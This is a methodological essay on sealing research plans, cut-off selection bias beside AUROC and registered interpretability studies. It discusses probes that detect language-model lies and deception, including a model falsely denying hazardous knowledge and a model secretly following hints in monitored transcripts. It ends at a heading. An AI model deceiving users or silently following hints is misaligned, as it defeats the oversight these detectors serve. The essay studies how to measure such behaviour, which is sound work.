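*ContextEcho*'s anonymised review copies failed some of their hash checks, and the only evidence that its plans came before the results is the date at the top of each plan. Thirteen plans have lock dates from 23 to 29 April 2026, and the other two are dated but unsigned drafts. The authors could have typed any date before hashing the files. A free timestamp on the table of hashes would have been much better evidence.

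*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* discloses more about what its eleven seals can prove. It reports when each plan was committed and when data collection began, and states that the author's machine set the commit dates. It also lists the seal of an experiment that never ran, so readers can account for every plan.

One study gave models a 400-step bookkeeping task and tested whether they made more errors in recognising repeated records after step 200 than before it. The author chose this test after three trial runs had suggested it, and committed it to git at 17:40 on 12 August. The formal seal came too late, at 21:47, after the author had read the results table. The paper therefore describes the test as "developed on preliminary data" and does not call it pre-registered.

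The finding is still fairly convincing. According to the git history, 17 of the 20 runs started after the author committed the test, and in those 17 the error rate rose from 0.0022 to 0.012 per step. Data collected after that commitment are better evidence than an earlier date on the seal would have been, although readers still have to trust the author's clock for the order of events.

Xu and Chen have the best evidence for the date of their plan. They studied harnesses, meaning the prompts, settings and answer-reading rules around a language model. They registered the fourth of their studies on OSF at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 and committed the plan to git four minutes later. The automated searches that had to finish before the test took another 53 hours, so even a Bitcoin timestamp would have been precise enough to establish the order. The registration stayed private until they posted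 the paper, but readers can rely on OSF for the date.

Xu and Chen also planned to commit a second set of hashes before the first replication call. These would cover the exact text of every request to the models, so readers could check that no request changed once answers started coming in. Instead, Xu and Chen's software saved the hashes on their own machine just before each evaluation. They disclosed this in an addendum before the searches began, but did not class it as a deviation.

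After Xu and Chen had read the results, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed the study and pointed out that the missing hashes were a deviation under their own rules, and that any deviation made all the study's claims merely descriptive. Xu and Chen withdrew the labels from the five of 12 claims that had met their criteria, although none of the report's 8,426 numbers had changed. This seems harsh, since the missing hashes probably would have matched, but it was the right decision because keeping the labels would have meant relaxing their own rule after seeing the results.

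Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, compared ways of using AI models to find bugs in code. Before submitting the paper, Kwon audited six of the study's eight sealed documents. Five had been sealed before measurement. The sixth contained the rule for judging a competing tool's output. It was last sealed at 00:07:24, 4 minutes and 17 seconds after scoring had begun. By then, seven of the eight units had been scored.

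The file beside that document held three hashes, so Kwon had resealed the document twice, but the first two versions no longer existed. The document predicted that the competing tool would have an error rate of at least 2.7 per cent, and the measured rate was 1.1 per cent. Kwon does not treat this failed prediction as a sign of honesty, because someone could have changed the judging rule to fit the results and left the prediction alone. The paper therefore does not claim that the rule was pre-registered.

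A trusted timestamp on all three hashes would have shown that an earlier version of the file existed before scoring, but nobody could have checked whether that version contained the same rule. Researchers who reseal a file therefore need to keep every version, along with a note of what changed and which results they had already seen.

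## How should a cut-off chosen on the test data be reported beside AUROC?

A well-dated plan can still leave the cut-off unspecified. The plan for the 40 transcripts uses AUROC as its main metric, which needs no cut-off, but readers will also want to know how many transcripts the probe classifies correctly, which does require one. If the plan doesn't name a cut-off, the researcher will probably try every one on the 40 labelled transcripts and report the best. Choosing the cut-off in-sample in this way makes even a useless probe look better than chance.

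### What the best cut-off adds to a useless probe

The usual way to pick a cut-off is to maximise Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so the same cut-off maximises both.

If n positives and n negatives are listed from the highest score to the lowest, and the cut-off is lowered past them one at a time, each positive raises J by 1/n and each negative lowers it by 1/n. J therefore follows a walk with n steps up and n steps down that starts and ends at zero, and the best cut-off is at its highest point. In the toy case of six transcripts, the order was positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative, so J went to 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Its highest value, 2/3, gives the balanced accuracy of 0.83 in that case's table.

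If the probe is useless, all C(2n, n) orders are equally likely. To count the walks that climb at least k steps above zero, take any such walk and reverse every step after it first reaches k. It now ends at 2k instead of zero, so it has n + k steps up. This matches each walk that reaches k with exactly one walk that ends at 2k, which gives:

chance of reaching k = C(2n, n + k) / C(2n, n)

The average highest point is the sum of these chances for k from 1 to n. The numerators add up to half of what remains of 4^n after removing the middle term, C(2n, n). Each step is worth 1/n, so:

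expected best J = (1/n) × (4^n / (2 × C(2n, n)) − 1/2)

For n = 20, 4^20 is about 7.98 times C(40, 20), so the expected best J is (3.99 − 0.5)/20, or 0.174. This is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.587, even though the scores carry no information about the class.

| Transcripts in each group | Expected best J | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy that luck reaches at most 5% of the time |
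|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.683 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.174 | 0.587 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.084 | 0.542 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.039 | 0.519 | 0.54 |

Quadrupling the number of transcripts roughly halves the bias from choosing the cut-off on the test data. With 20 transcripts in each group, a useless probe has a 17 per cent chance of classifying at least 26 of the 40 correctly if the researcher picks the best cut-off after seeing the scores. The chance is 4 per cent if the researcher instead fixes the cut-off in advance at a value that a useless probe's score exceeds half the time.

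The best J is the one-sided, two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap in one direction between the cumulative distributions of two samples. Here the samples are the positives' scores and the negatives' scores, and the gap at any cut-off is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A researcher who has already searched for a cut-off can get a valid p-value from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, because the test accounts for the search. For two groups of n, the p-value is roughly e^(−nJ²). A best J of 0.40 on the 40 transcripts, with 20 in each group, gives e^(−3.2), or about 0.04.

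The p-value shows whether the probe beats chance, but it doesn't correct the accuracy. Subtracting 0.087 from the reported figure wouldn't correct it either, because the inflation depends on how good the probe is. *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values* (Leeflang et al., 2008) simulated the same problem for a diagnostic test that truly identifies 84 per cent of sick people and 84 per cent of healthy ones. With the best cut-off chosen on the same data, studies of 40 people would report about 90 per cent for both, and studies of 200 people about 86 per cent. *Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic research* (Ewald, 2006) had already warned of this bias.

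AUROC doesn't use a cut-off, so it averages 0.5 for a useless probe at any sample size. A reader who sees an accuracy of 0.59 next to an AUROC of 0.50 can tell that the accuracy probably came from choosing the cut-off on the test data.

Reporting both numbers also gives readers a quick check on the cut-off. If a ROC curve only gets flatter from left to right, as it does for most well-behaved scores, the best balanced accuracy can't exceed the AUROC. When a paper reports a balanced accuracy above the AUROC, either the underlying curve gets steeper somewhere or the cut-off fits noise in that sample.

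### Where AUROC helps

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives two other reasons for using AUROC. It doesn't depend on how common the positives are, and it stays the same when the scores change but keep their order.

The second advantage matters when comparing probes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression gives scores centred on zero, but a probe that projects activations onto the difference between the two groups' averages does not, so no single cut-off would be fair to both. They reported AUROC with bootstrap intervals instead. (A bootstrap redraws the test items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and records how much the result varies.)

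A result at an arbitrary cut-off can mislead badly if it is reported without AUROC. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested lie-detection probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At the default cut-off of 0.5, one probe caught 90 per cent of the lies in a game where the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself. Its AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. With an AUROC that low, a probe that catches 90 per cent of the lies must also flag at least half of the honest answers.

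### When AUROC is in-sample too

AUROC removes the need to choose a cut-off, but other choices made on the test data can still inflate it. The best test AUROC of 30 layers is inflated for the same reason as the best test accuracy over many cut-offs. Bajwa and Poesio avoided this by choosing each layer with cross-validation on the training data.

The direction of the score is another choice. Moustafa and colleagues also tested their probes on cases where a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. Five types of probe, each at two depths, had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19. Reversing the scores would raise these to between 0.81 and 0.88, but lower the best result on the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16. Moustafa and colleagues left the scores as they were and reported that the probes rank this kind of lie backwards.

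For a useless probe on the 40 transcripts, choosing the direction afterwards raises the average AUROC from 0.50 to 0.57. If the researcher also picks the best cut-off, the average balanced accuracy rises from 0.587 to 0.626.

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a choice on real data. They used Jev, the commercial model that had passed the explanation-scoring test, to detect failures such as sycophancy and deception on 44 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they tried 15 to 40 ways of questioning Jev and combining its answers. To see whether questions written for a particular benchmark beat a generic one, they picked the best on half the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

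The tailored questions gained 0.006 in AUROC, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Picking them on the same items used for scoring would have added another 0.008, which is more than the gain itself and enough to make a doubtful improvement look convincing. This inflation is much smaller than what a search over 30 layers can produce, probably because the benchmarks average more than 160 items and differently worded questions get similar answers.

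Overlap between the training and test data inflates AUROC as well. Suppose ten of the 40 test transcripts, five positive and five negative, use questions that were also in the probe's training set. The probe has memorised those ten and scores the rest at random. The five memorised positives outscore all 20 negatives, which gives 100 correct pairs, and the other 15 positives outscore the five memorised negatives, which gives another 75. On average, half of the remaining 225 pairs are also ranked correctly by chance. The expected AUROC is then 287.5/400, or 0.72, although the probe does no better than chance on new transcripts.

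The overlap can be less obvious than a repeated question. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial mainly for medical researchers, gives the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. If recordings from one person fall on both sides of the split, a model can score well by recognising the person. For a claim about new people, the study has only 30 independent cases. Transcripts that share a question, a template or a hint raise the same problem, so the researcher should keep all transcripts from one question on the same side.

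### A different mix of cases

Even a valid AUROC measures a probe's performance only on the kind of data it was tested on. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had AUROCs from 0.948 to 1.000 on held-out examples of the type they were trained on. On role-playing dialogues, where a character has a reason to lie, the best probe's AUROC was 0.706.

How cases are grouped can also change the AUROC, even when the cases themselves stay the same. In *FREA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two chemists label 751 proposed chemical reactions as feasible or infeasible. The reactions came from four sources, whose shares of feasible reactions ranged from 11 to 85 per cent. To show the danger of pooling the sources, Yu and colleagues scored each reaction by its source's share of feasible reactions. All reactions from the same source therefore had the same score, which gave an AUROC of 0.5 within each source.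 Over the pooled reactions, the AUROC was 0.821.

Pooling can even reverse a comparison between two detectors. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example with three tasks. Detector A ranks the cases within each task perfectly, but it scores every case in the second task above every case in the first, and every case in the third above every case in the second. Detector B has an AUROC of about 0.71 on any mix of the tasks.

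| Mix of tasks | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| One task alone | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two tasks, equal shares | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three tasks, equal shares | 0.67 | 0.71 |

A has the higher AUROC on every single task and every pair of tasks, but the lower AUROC when all three tasks are present. This is possible because AUROC also compares positives from one task with negatives from another, and A gets about half of those comparisons wrong.

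Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for the same thing in published scores for 11,019 answers by one language model to questions from four tasks. In 66 of 595 comparisons between methods of estimating uncertainty, one method won on all four tasks but lost on some mix of them. All 66 reversals disappeared when they rescaled each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task. They treat the full range of mixes as a stress test because the worst mix may never occur in practice.

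If the 40 transcripts come from several question sets, the researcher should report the AUROC within each set as well as the pooled figure. The separate figures will be rough with only ten transcripts in a set, but a pooled AUROC of 0.72 when each set scores 0.50 would be a clear warning that the pooled figure reflects differences between the sets.

### Low false positive rates

Suppose a company uses a probe to monitor 100,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 involve a model secretly following a hint. If the probe catches half of these at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also raises 999 false alarms, so only 50 of its 1,049 alarms are real. The company needs to know how the probe performs at false positive rates of 1 per cent or lower, but AUROC averages over all rates up to 100 per cent.

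Two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false positive rates. Suppose probe A scores half of the positives above every negative but can't distinguish the other half from the negatives. Probe B scores half of the negatives below every positive but can't distinguish the other half from the positives. Both have an AUROC and a best balanced accuracy of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, A detects just over 50 per cent of the positives and B detects 2 per cent. B may be useful for ruling out harmless transcripts, but it is nearly worthless as an alarm.

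The remedy is to report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that lie detectors in real use would need strict limits on the false positive rate, but leave this measurement to future work.

The 40 transcripts include only 20 negatives, so each false positive raises the measured false positive rate by 5 percentage points. A measured rate of exactly 1 per cent requires at least 100 negatives.

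A hundred negatives is the bare minimum, for two reasons. First, one false alarm among 100 negatives is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.4 per cent (a 95 per cent interval). Second, the cut-off is in-sample again if the researcher sets it on those same negatives. Suppose the cut-off is the second-highest negative score, so that only one negative lies above it. A new negative is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places in the ranking, and two of those are above the cut-off. The true false positive rate therefore averages 2/101, or about 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent the paper would report. With 1,000 negatives and ten false alarms, the average is 11/1,001, or 1.1 per cent.

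Negatives are usually easy to collect, because most transcripts don't contain the behaviour. A researcher who can find only 20 positives may still be able to collect 1,000 negatives.

### Four alternatives to an in-sample cut-off

| Method | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off frozen on development data | A fair accuracy for one usable cut-off | The cut-off may not suit the new data |
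| Nested cross-validation | A fair accuracy without a separate test set | It tests a procedure and gives no single cut-off |
| Fixed false positive rate | The share of positives caught for a tolerable number of false alarms | It takes hundreds of negatives |
| Full ROC curve | The result at every cut-off | Readers may pick the best point themselves |

The simplest option is to fix the cut-off before testing. The researcher picks it on development transcripts, writes it in the plan and applies it unchanged to the test data. A useless probe then has an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

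Chen's preprint *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) shows how much a frozen cut-off can reveal. Some companies resell access to language models, and a customer may want to check whether two services run models from the same family. Chen tried a cheap test that sends 30 texts to both services and compares the token counts they report. If the two models split text in the same way, the counts should differ by the same amount every time. The score is the share of texts that show the most common difference.

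Of the 24 pairs of services, half were for development and half were held out. Each half had six pairs from the same family and six from different families. On the development half, the lowest same-family score was 0.789 and the highest different-family score was 0.533. Chen set the cut-off at 0.725, which gave a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on that half, then froze it with a hash.

Only six of the 12 held-out pairs could be scored, because some services limited the number of requests, refused them or left out the token counts. The frozen cut-off classified both different-family pairs correctly but only two of the four same-family pairs, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. With only four same-family pairs, the interval for the share classified correctly is wide, from 0.15 to 0.85.

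A useless score would have only a 1 in 924 chance of separating six positives from six negatives, so luck in choosing the cut-off can't easily explain the perfect development result. Chen's explanation is that the held-out half contained kinds of model pair missing from the development half, such as versions of one model family that split text differently. A cut-off chosen on the held-out pairs would have hidden some of the effect of this difference.

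The study also shows why a frozen cut-off needs AUROC beside it. Any cut-off between 0.533 and 0.789 would have made no errors on the development pairs, and one of the two missed pairs scored 0.544, so a cut-off of 0.54 would have caught it. Chen does not report an AUROC for the held-out pairs. The counts alone are compatible with any value from 0.5 to 1, so they don't show whether the score ranked the pairs badly or ranked them well on a lower scale. Chen rightly says that any new cut-off based on these failures would need a fresh held-out set.

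*FREA* gives both numbers. One of its detectors, BARTSmiles, is a chemistry model that scores a reaction by how likely it finds the products given the ingredients. Yu and colleagues chose its cut-off on 10,000 separate pairs, each made up of a recorded reaction and an artificially generated one, and then applied it to the reactions that the chemists had labelled. They also report how much accuracy this cost compared with a cut-off tuned on each source, which gives the last column:

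| Source of the reactions | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, frozen cut-off | Balanced accuracy, tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from planning models | 0.789 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| Experiments that yielded nothing | 0.795 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| Edits by language models | 0.661 | 0.604 | 0.677 |
| Artificially generated | 0.669 | 0.534 | 0.684 |

On the generated reactions, the frozen cut-off does barely better than guessing and accepts only 18 per cent of the feasible reactions. The AUROC of 0.669 shows that the scores contain some information and that the cut-off is in the wrong place.

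Part of the 15-point difference arises because the tuned cut-off was chosen on the same data used to measure its accuracy. That source had only 33 feasible reactions, and with so few, tuning would raise the accuracy of even a useless score by about 5 points. In the last two rows, the tuned accuracy is also higher than the AUROC, which suggests some luck. The real loss from freezing the cut-off is probably closer to 10 points than 15.

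A few fresh labels may be enough to reset a cut-off that doesn't suit new data. Guo and colleagues found that Jev ranked most failures well, but that its probabilities were often too high or too low for a given benchmark. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The median F1 was 0.706 at the default cut-off of 0.5 and 0.793 with a cut-off fitted on ten labelled items. On the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, however, fitting on ten items lowered F1 slightly, by 0.025. A researcher who resets a cut-off this way has to exclude the items used to fit it from the final score.

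Nested cross-validation suits researchers who have no transcripts to spare for development. With the 40 transcripts, it would work like this:

1. Divide the transcripts into five groups of eight, keeping those that share a question together.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Use cross-validation within the other 32 to choose the layer and the cut-off.
4. Train the probe on those 32, apply the cut-off to the eight set aside, and record the result.
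5. Repeat until each group has been set aside once, then combine the results.

No transcript influences the choices used to classify it. If the researcher trains the probes from scratch and also uses five groups in the inner step, the formula from Baygin and colleagues gives 5 × (5 × 30 + 1), or 755, training runs, which is practical for a linear probe.

The result of nested cross-validation describes the procedure rather than a particular probe, since each of the five rounds may choose a different layer and cut-off. Anyone who wants to use the probe still has to choose one layer and one cut-off. Nested cross-validation also can't be sealed as convincingly as a single test, because the labels have to be open throughout. Baygin and colleagues note that it adds little when the method is fully specified and a large enough untouched test set exists, as in a confirmatory test.

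Publishing the full ROC curve takes the least effort, and for a small test set the researcher can publish all the scores and labels. Readers can then work out the result at whatever cut-off suits how they weigh false positives against false negatives, which the researcher can't know. But a reader who picks the best-performing cut-off from the curve gets the same inflated figure as a researcher who does so.

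Most probing papers do best to report AUROC with its interval, followed by accuracy at a frozen cut-off. Papers about monitoring should add the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. A result at a cut-off chosen on the test data can still show readers how well the probe might do after adjustment, provided the paper labels it as in-sample wherever it appears, including the abstract.

### A results paragraph for the 40 transcripts

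With invented figures, the results could read:

> On the 40 sealed transcripts (20 positive, 20 negative), the probe at layer 12 had an AUROC of 0.72 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.88), which meets the registered success threshold of 0.65. A classifier given only the words of the written reasoning had an AUROC of 0.61. The probe's lead of 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.28) is not statistically significant. At a cut-off of 0.50, which we fixed on development transcripts before opening the answer key, the probe classified 26 of the 40 correctly (balanced accuracy 0.65, interval 0.50 to 0.78). After opening the key, we searched the same 40 transcripts for the cut-off with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates. This in-sample cut-off, 0.38, classified 29 correctly (balanced accuracy 0.725). This result is exploratory and probably overstates how well the probe would do on new transcripts.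 Under the same search, a probe whose scores were unrelated to the labels would have an average balanced accuracy of 0.587 and would reach 0.725 about 2 per cent of the time. Twenty negatives are too few to estimate the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. We publish all 40 scores and labels with the paper.

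## What have registered interpretability studies found, and what happened when plans failed?

Registered interpretability studies have had results as mixed as those for the 40 transcripts, which included a pass, an inconclusive comparison and an exploratory figure. TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, an informal forerunner from 2023, invited readers to forecast a project's findings before the team published them. The team was studying a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese had always been near the top-right corner, and readers had to predict what the network would do when the cheese was somewhere else.

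Team members had recorded their own predictions as they worked, and TurnTrout promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. One question for readers was whether the team could send the mouse to chosen squares in most mazes by editing at most 10 per cent of the activations. One reader put the probability at 25 per cent and another at 90, so nobody could fairly claim afterwards that the answer had been obvious. Other questions were about what the team would conclude, and the second reader answered "conclude what you want". The complaint was fair, because the team itself would judge whether such a forecast came true.

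The five studies below used fixed rules instead. One is a workshop paper, and the other four seem to have had no peer review.

### A ledger of 42 predictions

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how a language model can learn a rule and then lose it in the same training run. After 925 training steps on web text, their small model, with 11.5 million parameters, got 94 per cent of test items right on continuing phrases like "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". By step 3,500 it got almost none right, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule.

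Their hypothesis was that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. They committed each metric, threshold and prediction to git before reading the data it applied to. A prediction was unscoreable if the measurement failed its own checks or if an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities. The ledger of outcomes looks like this:

| What the predictions were about | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
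|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Survival in two kinds of text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Publicly released models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How much support a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Changes inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing support | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring support | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timing of the restored support | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing support for a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
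| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The rule survived in all nine runs on simple children's stories, which often support it, and in none of the nine runs on web text. When Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" wherever the stories supported the rule, the model lost the rule in all three runs. They then added support for the rule to the web text, at up to three times the density that sustains it in the stories. They had predicted that this would restore the rule, but it did not in any run.

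That failure became half of the paper's main claim, that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore. The plan had defined failure in advance, so readers can be fairly sure that the restoration failed. The explanations for the failure came later and need separate tests.

One possible explanation was bad timing, since about 36 per cent of the added support arrived after the model had lost the rule. After reading the first results but before starting any of the new runs, Li and Sreedhar wrote a dated amendment setting out what they would conclude from each possible outcome. They then added all the support before the point of collapse, and again none of the three runs recovered. In one run, accuracy reached 100 per cent while the extra support continued, but fell once it stopped.

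A medium level of removal destroyed the rule in all three runs, as predicted, but it also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so under the plan they had to count the prediction as unscoreable. They also predicted that some unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", but the plan did not define this, so they chose a margin of 0.05 just before scoring. The choice did not affect the result, because those scores stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

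The score of 22 out of 42 doesn't measure how good the theory is, because several predictions concern the same runs and some were much easier to pass than others. One pass required the damage to increase at every step across four levels of removal, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The count also depends on how you divide up the predictions. For removing and restoring support, Li and Sreedhar report five correct out of eight scored predictions in the text, but six out of nine in their ledger.

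Both predictions about how much support a rule needs failed. The registered counting method missed girls' names in the web text. The researchers found afterwards that a simpler count fits the results, so they plan to test it on 18 training runs that nobody has evaluated yet. This is the right way to treat a new hypothesis, but the test will be limited because the new runs use the same two bodies of text, so the counts will not change. The runs can show whether the outcomes repeat, but not whether the simpler count works for other rules or texts.

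### A failed measure and its replacement

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to give each concept its own feature, but it sometimes merges "apple", "banana" and "pear" into a general "fruit" feature. Researchers call this feature absorption. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when it should happen. Suppose k fruits are present at once, every feature in use costs λ, and α measures how far each fruit differs from fruit in general. Separate features describe the fruits perfectly, while a shared feature loses the differences between them:

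cost of separate features = λk

cost of one shared feature = λ + α²k

The shared feature therefore gives a lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). Word families with a higher threshold should show less absorption.

They registered a test of this on Pythia-160m, using 50 families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The correlation between threshold and absorption had to be −0.6 or lower to pass, and anything above −0.3 would falsify the prediction. The measured correlation was +0.41, which falsified it.

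Zhang and colleagues blame much of this on family size. They had measured absorption as the share of a family's examples that had the same strongest feature. In a family of K words, one feature would be strongest in about 1/K of examples by chance, so small families looked more absorbed. They had also used K in place of k in the formula, which gave small families higher thresholds. Both choices raised the correlation. But they acknowledge that the theory may also be at fault, because a check that did not depend on family size gave evidence against it.

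They then used the same 50 families to develop a new measure. It compares how well the autoencoder's features match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual words. The shared direction is an average at layer 6, but at layer 11 it is the direction in which the family's activations vary most. After freezing both versions, they tested them on new families:

| Measure | Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
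|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Original 50 | +0.41 | −0.35 |
| Replacement | Original 50 | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Replacement | New (75 at layer 6, 41 at layer 11) | −0.605 | −0.914 |

The replacement figures also correct for family size. None of 500 random regroupings of the words produced a correlation as strong as either of the last two.

The new families are good evidence that the pattern did not come only from the search for a measure. But they come from the same model and the same set of autoencoders, and because the definition differs at each layer, it is unclear what the theory predicts for a third layer. The original prediction still failed. A registered replication on other parts of Pythia-160m and on the larger Pythia-410m also failed, with correlations of +0.12 and +0.49.

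Zhang and colleagues report all this in the body and appendices, but their abstract mentions the successful holdout and omits the failed test that came before it. An abstract that reports a replacement test should also report the failed registered test it replaced.

### A result in the opposite direction

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, measured holonomy in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Holonomy is the kind of rotation you see when you carry an arrow around a triangle on a globe without turning it, and it comes back pointing in a different direction. Richards predicted that the rotation per unit of area around small loops would be larger in planes defined by two active sparse autoencoder features than in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature.

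The plan counted a difference as material only if holonomy was at least 25 per cent higher, or 0.223 on a logarithmic scale. The 95 per cent interval decided the verdict:

- **Corroborated:** the whole interval is above 0.223.
- **Falsified:** the whole interval is below 0.223.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes 0.223.
- **Undefined:** the planes are too different for a fair comparison.

Across 390 text passages, planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy (a difference of −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149), so the prediction that they would have more failed.

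Richards calls this "materially less", which slightly overstates the result. By the same standard in reverse, the whole interval would have to be below −0.223, but it extends to −0.149, a reduction of 14 per cent. "Falsified" is also a broad verdict under these rules. A second hypothesis, that holonomy grows with the size of the activation within the plane, received it too, although its interval (−0.227 to 0.039) is compatible with no effect. If a reversal is possible, a plan should have a separate verdict for it.

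The third hypothesis was that holonomy would rise steadily from random to mixed to active planes. The random planes had much smaller activations than the others, so no fair comparison was possible, and the plan's fallback rule left the hypothesis undefined.

Richards revised the plan once, before the experiment. The pilot measurements used to choose the sample size came from the wrong side of a layer, so Richards repeated them on passages reserved for the pilot, recalculated the sample size and froze the plan again. Richards had not yet used any of the main experiment's passages, so the test remained confirmatory.

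In exploratory checks run after the verdict, distortion in the measuring procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the difference between the planes. The reversal may therefore be partly a measurement artifact. Richards leaves the cause open and does not claim that meaningful features reduce holonomy.

### A label for every analysis

Suppose a model solves a + b − c and a probe can read a + b from its activations. The model may have computed a + b on the way to the answer, or the probe may be combining copies of a and b by itself. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, developed a series of tests to tell these apart. The project involved dozens of analyses, and an appendix gives the status and outcome of each one:

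| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pre-registered | Merin froze the thresholds and possible verdicts before the run |
| Post hoc, rule before running | The idea came from earlier results, but Merin wrote down how to read the outcome first |
| Exploratory | The code contained a decision rule before the data, but there was no frozen plan |
| Pilot | Merin used the run to design a later test |
| Post hoc, no rule | Merin decided how to read the outcome after seeing it |

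This is much more useful than one sentence saying that a project was pre-registered. (Merin's "exploratory" is stricter than the usual meaning, which would cover all but the first row.)

Even a study with the top label needs a note about what the researcher already knew. Merin's first study of a + b produced a result of 0.118, below the registered threshold of 0.15. After seeing that near miss, Merin set the threshold for the second study at 0.025, and it passed with a result that would have failed the old threshold. Both studies were pre-registered, but the pass is weaker evidence than readers would assume from the label. The appendix mentions the lower threshold in the same row as the result.

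One test switched between addition and subtraction. If a model computes the intermediate value, its activations should encode a + b in addition problems and a − b in subtraction problems. Merin first compared how accurately probes could read each value. This comparison failed at a point where the answer was known, just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the computed value. Probes there could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the correct function from the others.

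Merin replaced accuracy with the share of variation in the activations that each value explains. Merin then simulated 420 data sets in which nothing had computed the value. The highest score was 0.19, so Merin set the threshold at 0.30. The new version scored 0.65 on new problems in Qwen2.5-7B. The second control model got 78 per cent of its problems right, below the required 80, so its result did not count. Another model was excluded at the pilot stage, and a third, Mistral-7B, scored 0.48.

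Replacing a control after a disappointing result would normally be a warning sign, but this replacement is easier to accept because the model had failed at arithmetic and Merin had already frozen the statistic. The test later failed its registered standard for specificity when one of 270 new simulated data sets passed.

Merin also applied the new test to old data from Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times. The result was 0.63, above the threshold. Merin had registered this analysis, but according to its label, the old test's result on the same data was already known. Results on new problems would have been stronger evidence.

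The frozen code did not always match the frozen plan. One script required 90 per cent accuracy when the plan required 50, and another left out a check on the experiment's design. When Merin ran the missing check, the result was 0.098, just under the 0.10 at which the design would have failed. A plan should therefore specify whether the text or the code takes precedence if they conflict. Li and Sreedhar gave the text precedence in their experiments on removing and restoring support. They wrote a second scoring program from the registered wording alone, and required both programs to agree on made-up results before reading any real ones.

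### Goodfire's preferred method loses

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* describes a test at Goodfire, an interpretability company that was working on parameter decomposition. This technique splits a network's weights into many small components and then groups them into mechanisms. The registered primary method, Fisher cosine, groups components that have similar effects on the output. The main alternative, coactivation, groups components that matter for the same inputs.

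Mayner predicted that Fisher would be better at recovering known mechanisms. On this scale, 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance:

| Test | Fisher | Coactivation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 published decompositions | −0.012 | 0.992 |
| 27 artificial decompositions | 0.361 | −0.002 |

The prediction clearly failed on the published decompositions. Fisher did no better than a shuffled control, and coactivation performed best in all four groups of networks.

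In the second row, Fisher leads coactivation on the artificial decompositions, but Mayner treats this as a special case and not as a win. The plan counted a comparison with coactivation only if coactivation could distinguish pairs of components from the same mechanism with an AUROC of at least 0.60, and on these decompositions it could not. Fisher's lead over a method that wasn't working is poor evidence for Fisher, though a different paper could easily have made it the headline result.

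The plan also included a language model with 67 million parameters. Mayner had promised that no document would supply text to both the development and test sets, but the data did not record which document each passage came from. The original question therefore went unanswered.

Mayner then wrote a new protocol for an amended question, this time separating the data by passage. The new question was whether either of two other methods, tangent-field and K-FAC, beat coactivation at finding groups of components that preserve the model's predictions. Both did worse than coactivation on the sealed test passages, as did Fisher, which was now only a control. This result answers the amended question but can't fully replace the original test, because two passages from one document could still have ended up in different sets.

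### An informal test on silent hint-following

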